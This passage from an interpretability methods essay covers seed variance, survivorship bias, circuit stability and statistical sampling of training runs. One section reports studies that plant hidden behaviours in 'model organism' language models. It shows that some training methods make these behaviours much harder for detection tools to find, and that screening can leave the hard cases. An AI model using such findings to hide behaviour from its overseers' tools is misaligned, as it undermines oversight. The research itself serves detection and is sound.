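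A model with 1.5 billion parameters had no failing group at the 10% mixture. The main text gives 80 resets for this model too, but an appendix gives 20. If 20 is correct, a true failure rate of up to about 17% could still have produced no failures.

These runs shared almost all their starting weights, so they are much less independent than 80 full training runs would be. The two groups also differed mainly in whether the model could answer in the right format. The experiment is good evidence that a real language model's results can split into two groups depending on the seed, but weak evidence about how often full-scale training fails.

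Larger models do not always vary less across random seeds. Zhao and colleagues also trained networks of several sizes, with 80 seeds per size, to turn statements into questions, the task on which Qin and colleagues had found competing rules. When the training mixture mostly encouraged the main-auxiliary rule, three-layer networks scored around 70% on the sentences that separate the two rules. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger networks applied a rule more consistently, but which rule they applied differed between seeds.

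### What was missing before a skill appeared?

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts failures and also examines the models' internals. It uses Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved 154 copies, called checkpoints, during each training run. It tests ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

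In the main task, the model reads a string, then the same string without its last item, and has to supply that item. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten seeds succeeded at 160 million parameters, as did all ten at 410 million. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but the timing varied between seeds of the same size.

Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%. The result also comes from a single example of the task. When the team tried several examples, only seven of the ten largest models solved them all.

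To find out what changed when a model acquired the skill, the team compared the first checkpoint that gave the right answer with the one just before it, running both on the same text. In the earlier checkpoint, the team replaced one head's attention pattern (the weights the head gave to each position) with the pattern from the later one. The team left everything else in the earlier checkpoint unchanged, including the information available at each position.

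After testing every head separately, the team combined the 16 replacements that raised the probability of the right answer most. Together they recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The earlier checkpoint could therefore already do the rest of the calculation, and mainly lacked the ability to attend to the right places. In the repetition task, one important head had begun to attend to the preceding token (a word or piece of text) and another to the item the model had to copy.

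This approach is useful for studying failures alongside successes, but Baherwani and colleagues did not examine the seeds that never learned the skill. Both checkpoints in each comparison came from a run that eventually succeeded. The runs that never succeeded may have lacked only the same attention patterns, or something else as well. Transplanting patterns into them from a successful seed would be harder than transplanting within a run, because heads in the same position can do different jobs in different seeds.

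One of the team's toy tasks comes closer to testing failed runs. The network had to predict rows of cells, where each new cell depended on a few neighbouring cells in the row before. With 512 cells per row, no network made any progress in 10,000 steps. But when the team pushed the attention towards the right cells from the start, the network learned almost immediately.

The work on Pythia also involved a legibility filter. Many of the heads with the largest effects, especially in early checkpoints, were shifting their attention towards the first token regardless of the text. The team discarded these heads to concentrate on ones with interpretable behaviour. The remaining heads recovered most of the skill, so the conclusion about attention probably stands, but the list of heads involved is incomplete.

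### What stays the same across seeds and sizes?

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports an encouraging early result. It examines how Pythia models complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John handed a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". In the circuit that finds this answer, some attention heads detect that John appears twice, others pass this information on, and a third group copies the remaining name.

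At each step, the team measured how much of the total effect came from the known types of head. If a different mechanism had taken over, this share should have fallen. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, it generally stayed above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. Individual heads did change function. In the 160-million-parameter model, for instance, one name-copying head suddenly stopped copying names partway through training, and other heads took over.

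The results from Tigges and colleagues are good evidence that the circuit is stable among models that have it. However, they left out the 70-million-parameter model because it had not learned the task, and they began measuring only after every type of head had appeared. They also compared sizes and checkpoints, but not seeds. Baherwani and colleagues later tested one sentence of the kind used in the task on ten seeds per size, and found that most models of about 124 million parameters often lacked the skill. GPT-2 small, in which earlier researchers first mapped the circuit, is that size.

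The two teams used different standards, which may explain part of the contrast. Tigges and colleagues compared the model's scores for the two names, while Baherwani and colleagues required the right name to be the model's top prediction out of all possible tokens.

Before asking whether two models share a mechanism, researchers need to decide what counts as the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which mechanisms can correspond:

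| Correspondence | What the two mechanisms have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job |
| Developmental | They form at a similar point in training |
| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | They interact with other parts of the model in the same way |
| Configurational | They have a similar geometry, for instance in the model's weights |

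Trott regards the first as the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same. The others show how far the similarity goes, and therefore which findings a researcher can carry over between models. If two models have heads that do the same job in different layers, a finding about what those heads do may apply to both models, but a list of head numbers will not.

Trott tested the idea on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. These heads formed at nearly the same time at every size, after around 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The layer in which they formed was much less consistent. Even among the smallest models, the heads appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others.

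Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more strongly. Part of the difference in strength may arise because Trott tracked the strongest head in each model, and larger models have more heads to choose from. Trott also measured only where the heads attended, not whether the models used them for anything, so the results are about development and position more than function.

The Pythia results suggest that a simple component can be almost universal even when a skill that depends on it is not. Small models reliably developed heads that attend to the preceding token, but some never learned to repeat a string. Finding a familiar component in a new model is therefore weak evidence that the model has the whole mechanism. Baherwani et al. and Tigges et al. both warn that harder skills could behave differently, since larger models may be able to carry them out in more ways.

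### Planted behaviours that are easier or harder to find

Interpretability researchers also select models by how they make them. They often test whether their tools can find hidden behaviour by training a language model to behave in a particular unwanted or unusual way. They call such a model a "model organism". If the usual ways of making model organisms leave obvious traces, the tools will look better than they are.

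In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made 61 model organisms from two language models with about a billion parameters each. They planted three harmless behaviours: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

The team used seven training methods. Three added the behaviour to a finished model, using example conversations, documents that describe the behaviour, or pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Another three did the same but mixed in an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, which they consider more realistic, went back to an earlier stage of the model's original training and changed or added less than 2.5% of the data. The team also made 96 more models by training a fresh copy of one language model on answers from an altered copy of the other.

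A behaviour that appears more often is easier to find, so the team adjusted the training until the versions showed each behaviour about equally often. Nearly all came within six percentage points of the version made by the seventh method. The tools then had to identify the behaviour from unrelated prompts. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal values. In the main tests, it received the difference between the altered model's values and the original's.

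| How the model acquired the behaviour | Average accuracy of the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training within the original training process | 10.8% |
| Learning from an altered model's answers, all sources | 16.3% |
| Learning from a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Learning from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Learning from a model trained on preferred and rejected answers | 5.6% |

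Although the models behaved similarly, the tool succeeded about seven times as often in the first row as in the last. Results from three other tools also varied widely. The ranking of the methods changed across behaviours and language models, though the seventh often produced models that were among the hardest to interpret. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with the oracle, it made the behaviour harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

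Changing the order of the training data made little difference, but this is weak evidence that randomness in training is unimportant. Szablewski and colleagues tested the change only on the cake models. The tools could hardly read any version of those models, so the scores had little room to vary.

A developer who tests a tool only on models trained on example conversations could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works. A legibility filter causes a similar error, but here the selection happens when the developer chooses a training method. Nobody knows which of the methods best imitates behaviour that arises by accident. The team's more realistic method changed only one stage of training, and the models were small, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for the largest current systems.

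### Released models are survivors too

Someone who studies only successful networks can reply that the public never encounters the failed ones. Developers typically try training recipes on smaller models, abandon runs that go badly, and test a model before releasing it. Trott makes a related point, that the models available for study reflect particular research and commercial interests and do not represent all possible models. If a claim concerns a released model, a survivor is the right thing to study, just as an engineer certifying a returning aircraft should inspect that aircraft and doesn't need to work out where the missing ones were hit.

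This defence is sound for claims about a particular model, such as the claim that it contains a certain circuit. It is also sound for claims about released models in general, if researchers examine a fair sample of them.

Successful toy models can't be assumed to represent released models, because the two groups are selected differently. A toy model may enter a study because it scored 100% on held-out sums and its embeddings formed clean circles. Developers release a language model because it is useful, affordable and acceptable in testing, and they are unlikely to reject one for having untidy embeddings. A mechanism could therefore be common in successful toy models and rare in released ones.

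The reply also doesn't apply to the next model. Suppose 60% of runs of a training recipe acquire a skill. The released model may have the skill, while a successor trained the same way with a new seed may not. Even an accurate analysis of the released model would not reveal this. It also could not explain why training produced the skill, because that requires a comparison with runs in which the skill did not appear.

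Even when researchers study the right model, they can select what they report. If they describe only the heads or features they can interpret, their account may be true of those parts but misleading about the whole model.

Screening models before release can also make hidden behaviour harder to find in those that are released, because it removes mostly the easy cases. In an invented example, 20 candidate models have an unwanted behaviour, which is easy to find in ten and hard to find in the other ten. A tool that catches 90% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones catches ten of the 20. The developer withholds those ten and releases the rest, one easy case and nine hard ones. A second tool with the same two rates, whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, would catch only about 18% of the released cases. Tests on model organisms with easily found behaviours would suggest a rate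 closer to 90%, because they use the kind of case that screening has mostly removed.

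## How should runs be sampled and reported?

Unlike researchers who study released language models, those who train toy models can train as many networks as they need and keep the ones that fail. They can therefore measure how common a mechanism is by defining a population of networks and drawing a random sample from it.

### Defining the population

The population of runs should be defined precisely enough to sample from. "Networks that learn modular addition" is too vague, but a researcher can draw a new member of "one-layer transformers of width 128, trained with fixed hyperparameters on a random 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 113, for up to 40,000 epochs" by changing the seed. Trott calls such a population a reference class, and deliberately chose a narrow one for the study of Pythia's attention heads. Trott reasoned that if findings carry over between models at all, they should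 do so between seeds and sizes of the same model.

To make a claim about a wider population of runs, a researcher needs a rule for sampling from it. If width and weight decay vary, the researcher has to state the range of each and how often each value occurs, because the prevalence of a result depends on that mixture.

The runs should also differ in everything that the claim treats as chance. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) studied the sources of chance variation in five ordinary machine-learning tasks, training 200 times for each source and changing only that source. Changing which examples the network trained on caused the most variation in test performance, and changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much. Yet researchers at the time usually varied only the starting weights.

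Runs that share a training set are not independent, and training more of them does not solve the problem. Let σ² be the variance of a single run's result and ρ the average correlation between runs that share a training set. The variance of the average over k runs is then

σ²/k + ρσ² × (k − 1)/k

Only the first term shrinks as k grows. If the correlation is 0.2, then 100 runs on one training set give about as much information as five runs on separate training sets. The same calculation applies to a prevalence, such as the one Wu and colleagues estimated from 100 S₅ networks trained on the same pairs.

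Before the main runs start, the researcher should fix the hyperparameters, seeds, training limit, accuracy threshold and rule for recognizing each mechanism. Barez and colleagues' protocol for evaluating interpretability work also starts with the scope of the study and the criteria for success. Exploratory runs can help the researcher choose settings, but they should use different seeds and be reported separately. Otherwise, the lucky runs that led a team to choose a setting will also count as evidence about it.

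### Choosing which networks to open

The count includes every planned run, even any that crashed. The researcher then randomly selects some successful runs and some failed ones to examine closely. If nobody examines the failed runs, the study can give only bounds on how common a property is across all runs, and these may be very wide.

Random selection matters because researchers are tempted to start with the network that has the cleanest plot. Where possible, the people who classify the networks should not know which ones succeeded. They should use a stated measure, with cutoffs chosen on other networks. The possible labels must include "unclassified", because otherwise a network that uses an unknown mechanism will end up in a known category.

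### How many networks are enough?

Suppose a researcher examines ten networks and all ten add by rotation. If the true prevalence of rotation is p, the chance of this result is p¹⁰, which is 2.5% when p is about 69% and lower for any smaller p. The 95% exact interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so it runs from about 69% to 100%.

If none of n networks has a mechanism, its prevalence could still be as high as about 3/n, the one-sided 95% upper limit. This limit comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Finding no examples in 30 networks is therefore consistent with a prevalence of 10%. A two-sided 95% interval has a slightly higher upper limit, about 3.7/n, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at that end.

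The same equation gives the number of networks needed for a 95% chance of seeing a mechanism at least once:

| Prevalence of the mechanism | Networks needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Nanda and colleagues examined five networks with their main settings. A mechanism present in 20% of such networks would be absent from all five about one time in three.

Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend 29 runs, but the match with the table is a coincidence. They calculated how many runs of each of two training procedures are needed to detect reliably that one beats the other at least 75% of the time.

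Measuring how common a mechanism is takes more networks than finding it once. Wu and colleagues judged that 55 of their 100 S₅ networks fit their explanation, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 65%, before allowing for the networks' shared training set. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many networks.

### Runs that had not finished

Runs that have not grokked when training stops are censored, like patients who are still alive when a medical study ends. Medical researchers often analyze censored data with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, as in *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026). *Too much information* (2022) applies the estimator to logic-solving programs that were stopped before finishing, which are very similar to training runs stopped before grokking.

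At each time when at least one run groks, let d be the number that grok and n the number that were still training without having grokked just before. The estimated share of runs that have not grokked by time t is

S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over all grokking times up to t

Here is an invented example with ten runs, two of which end early because of a computer fault:

| Steps | What happens | Runs still waiting to grok just before | Estimated share not yet grokked |
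|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Two runs grok | 10 | 80% |
| 40,000 | Two runs grok | 8 | 60% |
| 50,000 | A fault ends two runs | 6 | 60% |
| 60,000 | One run groks | 4 | 45% |
| 80,000 | One run groks | 3 | 30% |
| 100,000 | Training stops | 2 | 30% |

The estimated grok-rate by 100,000 steps is therefore 70%. Counting the two interrupted runs as failures would give 60%, and leaving them out would give 75%. The last column plotted against time is a descending step curve that drops below 50% at 60,000 steps, the estimated median grokking time.

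The method assumes that the time at which observation stops is unrelated to when the event would have happened. Krstajic (2017), in *How real is the random censorship model in medical studies?*, warns against taking this for granted and distinguishes patients who drop out from those whose observation ends because the study does. A training limit fixed in advance is like the planned end of a study, so it satisfies the assumption. Stopping runs early because they look unpromising violates it by removing the runs least likely to grok, which makes the estimated grok-rate too high. A run whose training broke down will never grok, so researchers should keep it in the count as a failure until the limit rather than treat it as unfinished.

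### Comparing two settings with the same seeds

To compare two settings, a researcher can use the same seeds for both, so that each pair of runs has the same starting weights, training examples and data order. Suppose 60 of 100 runs grok with weight decay A, and 70 of 100 with weight decay B. If all 200 runs were independent, the difference of 10 percentage points would have a standard error of 6.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

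Now suppose the results by seed are these:

| | Groks with B | Does not grok with B |
|---|---|---|
| **Groks with A** | 55 | 5 |
| **Does not grok with A** | 15 | 25 |

Most seeds have the same outcome with both settings, so the standard error of the difference falls to 4.4 points. Of the 20 seeds whose outcome changed, 15 did better with B and 5 with A. By McNemar's test, which the Glimmer researcher used to compare thread counts, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The totals are unchanged, but the evidence for B is considerably stronger.

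Pairing runs by seed helps only if a seed that does well with one setting also tends to do well with the other. If the outcomes were unrelated, about 46 seeds would change outcome between settings, and pairing would gain nothing. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing anyway, since it does no harm. They also advise giving each source of randomness its own seed. A researcher can then match the training pairs even when the two networks have different architectures and matching their starting weights would mean little.

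### A worked report

In an invented example, a team wants to know how often one-layer transformers add by rotation when trained on addition modulo 113 with a particular set of hyperparameters. The team chooses the hyperparameters using 12 exploratory runs, then trains 100 networks, each with a new seed and a new random training set. A run succeeds if it reaches 99% held-out accuracy within 40,000 epochs. Two people separately classify each network whose internals the team examines, and if they disagree, the network counts as unclassified.

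| Group | Runs | Opened at random | Rotation | No rotation | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 70 | 30 | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| Failed, including two crashes | 30 | 20 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

Of the 30 successful networks the team opened, 24 (80%) add by rotation, with an exact confidence interval of 61% to 92%. If the four unclassified networks also use rotation, the count rises to 28 and the interval becomes 78% to 99%. The team therefore reports the outer limits, 61% to 99%. The same calculation for failed runs gives 6% to 73%, which is too wide to be of much use.

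For all runs together, the team can't simply add up the opened networks. That would give 28 out of 50, or 56%, but the team opened two thirds of the failures and only three sevenths of the successes, so failures are overrepresented. It has to weight each group by its share of all the runs:

0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 20% = 62%

The uncertainty in this figure has three sources: the sample of successes, the sample of failures and the grok-rate itself. If w is the share of runs that succeed, s and f are the prevalences among successes and failures, and the team opened 30 and 20 networks, the squared standard error is approximately

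w² × s(1 − s)/30 + (1 − w)² × f(1 − f)/20 + (s − f)² × w(1 − w)/100

The standard error is 6.4 percentage points, which gives an interval of about 49% to 75%. If all the unclassified networks used rotation, the estimate would be 80% and the upper end of the interval would be 90%. The overall prevalence could therefore be anywhere from about 49% to 90%.

The team might end its report: "With these settings, 70 of 100 runs generalized within 40,000 epochs, and we estimate that between 61% and 99% of such successful runs add by rotation." The team tried only one depth and one set of hyperparameters, so it could not claim that transformers in general add by rotation. It also could not claim that rotation makes networks generalize, because it did not encourage or block rotation during training.

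### When the analysis varies and the network doesn't

Two networks may appear to have different mechanisms because they really do, or because the analysis is unreliable. Three recent papers examine the second possibility in circuit discovery, in which a program searches a trained model for the parts or connections that produce a behaviour. All three keep the trained models fixed.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. They varied the example inputs, the strength of the noise used to disrupt the model, and the search settings. To vary the examples, they created 100 new datasets by sampling with replacement from the original, and searched for a circuit using each one. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard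 index, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

The average overlap was 0.56. Two circuits with 100 connections each would have this overlap if they shared about 72. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.80, but changing the search settings sometimes produced almost entirely different circuits. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is at least 0.8 across 100 resampled datasets, though their own circuits fell well short of this on average.

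Circuits with low overlap can still work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five Pythia models on copying a word from earlier in the text, and varied how common the input words were in the training data. For each model, they searched for a circuit three times in each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits in total. In the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same band had an average overlap of only 0.385, hardly more than the 0.366 for pairs from different bands.

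The connections found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own, which suggests that they weren't specialized for that band. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search had picked out different parts of essentially the same mechanism.

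A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have detected a real difference. The team therefore trained six small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Removing parts of these networks confirmed that copying and answering from memory relied on different components, and the same search and tests then detected the difference. The tests could still have missed specialization at particular word positions or in features within a component.

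Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, varied the examples by deleting some at random and looked for the parts of the circuit that stayed the same. In their image experiments, they deleted each example with a probability of 60%, repeated the search on 1,000 such reduced datasets, and sorted the components by how often the search chose them:

| Result over the repeated searches | Label |
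|---|---|
| Chosen more than 95% of the time | In the circuit |
| Left out more than 95% of the time | Not in the circuit |
| Anything else | Abstain |

With these settings, the method guarantees with 99.9% confidence that adding, removing or replacing any one example would not change a component's "in" or "out" label. Dropping the uncertain components also made the circuits for a standard image classifier 52% smaller and raised their accuracy when used alone from 83% to 95%.

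Anani and colleagues use "abstain" for uncertain components, much as a survey of runs would use "unclassified" for networks. They can leave those components out because they want a reliable circuit. But a researcher estimating prevalence should include the unclassified networks in the total, because leaving them out would filter the sample by legibility.

None of the three papers includes an experiment retraining the same model with new seeds, so they do not show how much mechanisms vary between runs. They do show that a researcher who finds different circuits in two runs should analyze each network more than once before concluding that the networks differ. Barez and colleagues recommend measuring stability as the average similarity between results obtained with different seeds. This measures variation between runs only if the networks were trained with different seeds. If only the interpretability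 tool's seed changes, it measures variation in the analysis.

### What do studies report now?

Reporting is uneven. Méloux and colleagues write that researchers seldom give uncertainty estimates for the circuits they discover. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluates interpretability projects by AI agents and by people. The most common consistency failure in the agents' reports was that they didn't test for statistical significance. Among the studies of modular addition, Kataria accounted for every run in the main sweep, while Zhong and colleagues gave percentages without saying how many networks they were based on.

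Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in training. They argue that researchers should study the training process, because an explanation of the process applies to every model it produces, while an explanation of one finished model may not apply to any other. In their view, averaging over seeds is a decision to treat the differences between seeds as noise. That decision may be right, but researchers need to make it deliberately and check it, or they cannot tell a general phenomenon from an accident of one run.

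A claim that neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects is too specific if another neuron does this job after retraining. Researchers should also predict results before training. For a survey of toy models, this could mean stating how common they expect a mechanism to be, then testing that prediction on models trained from new random seeds.

Biderman and colleagues argue that the randomness of training doesn't rule out a useful theory, since thermodynamics and genetics use statistics to deal successfully with random processes. They respond to those who think safety work can't wait for a deeper understanding by saying that short-term fixes are often necessary, but that many failures will recur until someone understands their causes. The paper makes a good case for studying many runs, but it does not say how many or how to choose them.

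### Objections to sampling many runs

The most practical objection is the time and compute required. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to extract their circuits, or a month on one GPU, and say that this limited how many times they could repeat the search. Close reading by people takes even longer. But toy models train quickly, and much of the procedure takes little time or compute for them. Recording their outcomes takes almost no extra work, and choosing ten networks at random takes no more work than choosing the ten clearest. Some automated checks, such as the accuracy proofs by Wu and colleagues, are also fast.

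Bouthillier and colleagues found a similar shortcut for benchmarks. Ideally, researchers would repeat the full hyperparameter search before each run, but this took 1,070 hours for 100 runs. Searching once and then randomizing everything else took 21 hours. This was less accurate, but generally much better than varying only the starting weights.

Automated measures find only what their designers already know about, which is a good reason to combine them with close reading. A team can apply the automated measure to every network, then closely read a random sample and the networks that the measure could not classify. Networks chosen because they were unclassified may reveal a new mechanism, but they should not count towards the estimate of its prevalence unless the team weights them to account for how it chose them. Close readers can also miss things. If they recognize a new mechanism only half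 the time, a 95% chance of finding one that is present in 10% of runs requires reading 59 randomly sampled networks instead of 29.

Trott argues that automating the analysis of each new model would not remove the need for a theory of what makes two models alike, because researchers would still need one to make sense of the results. Trott also accepts that a proper sample is impossible for now because developers have not released multiple seeds for most large models. Pythia is an exception, but even if all nine seeds that Trott used at one size shared a mechanism, the exact 95% confidence interval for its prevalence would extend down to about 66%.

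A researcher who claims only that a mechanism is possible doesn't need a sample of runs, because one network can show that. If that network was the best of many, the researcher should still report how many they tried.
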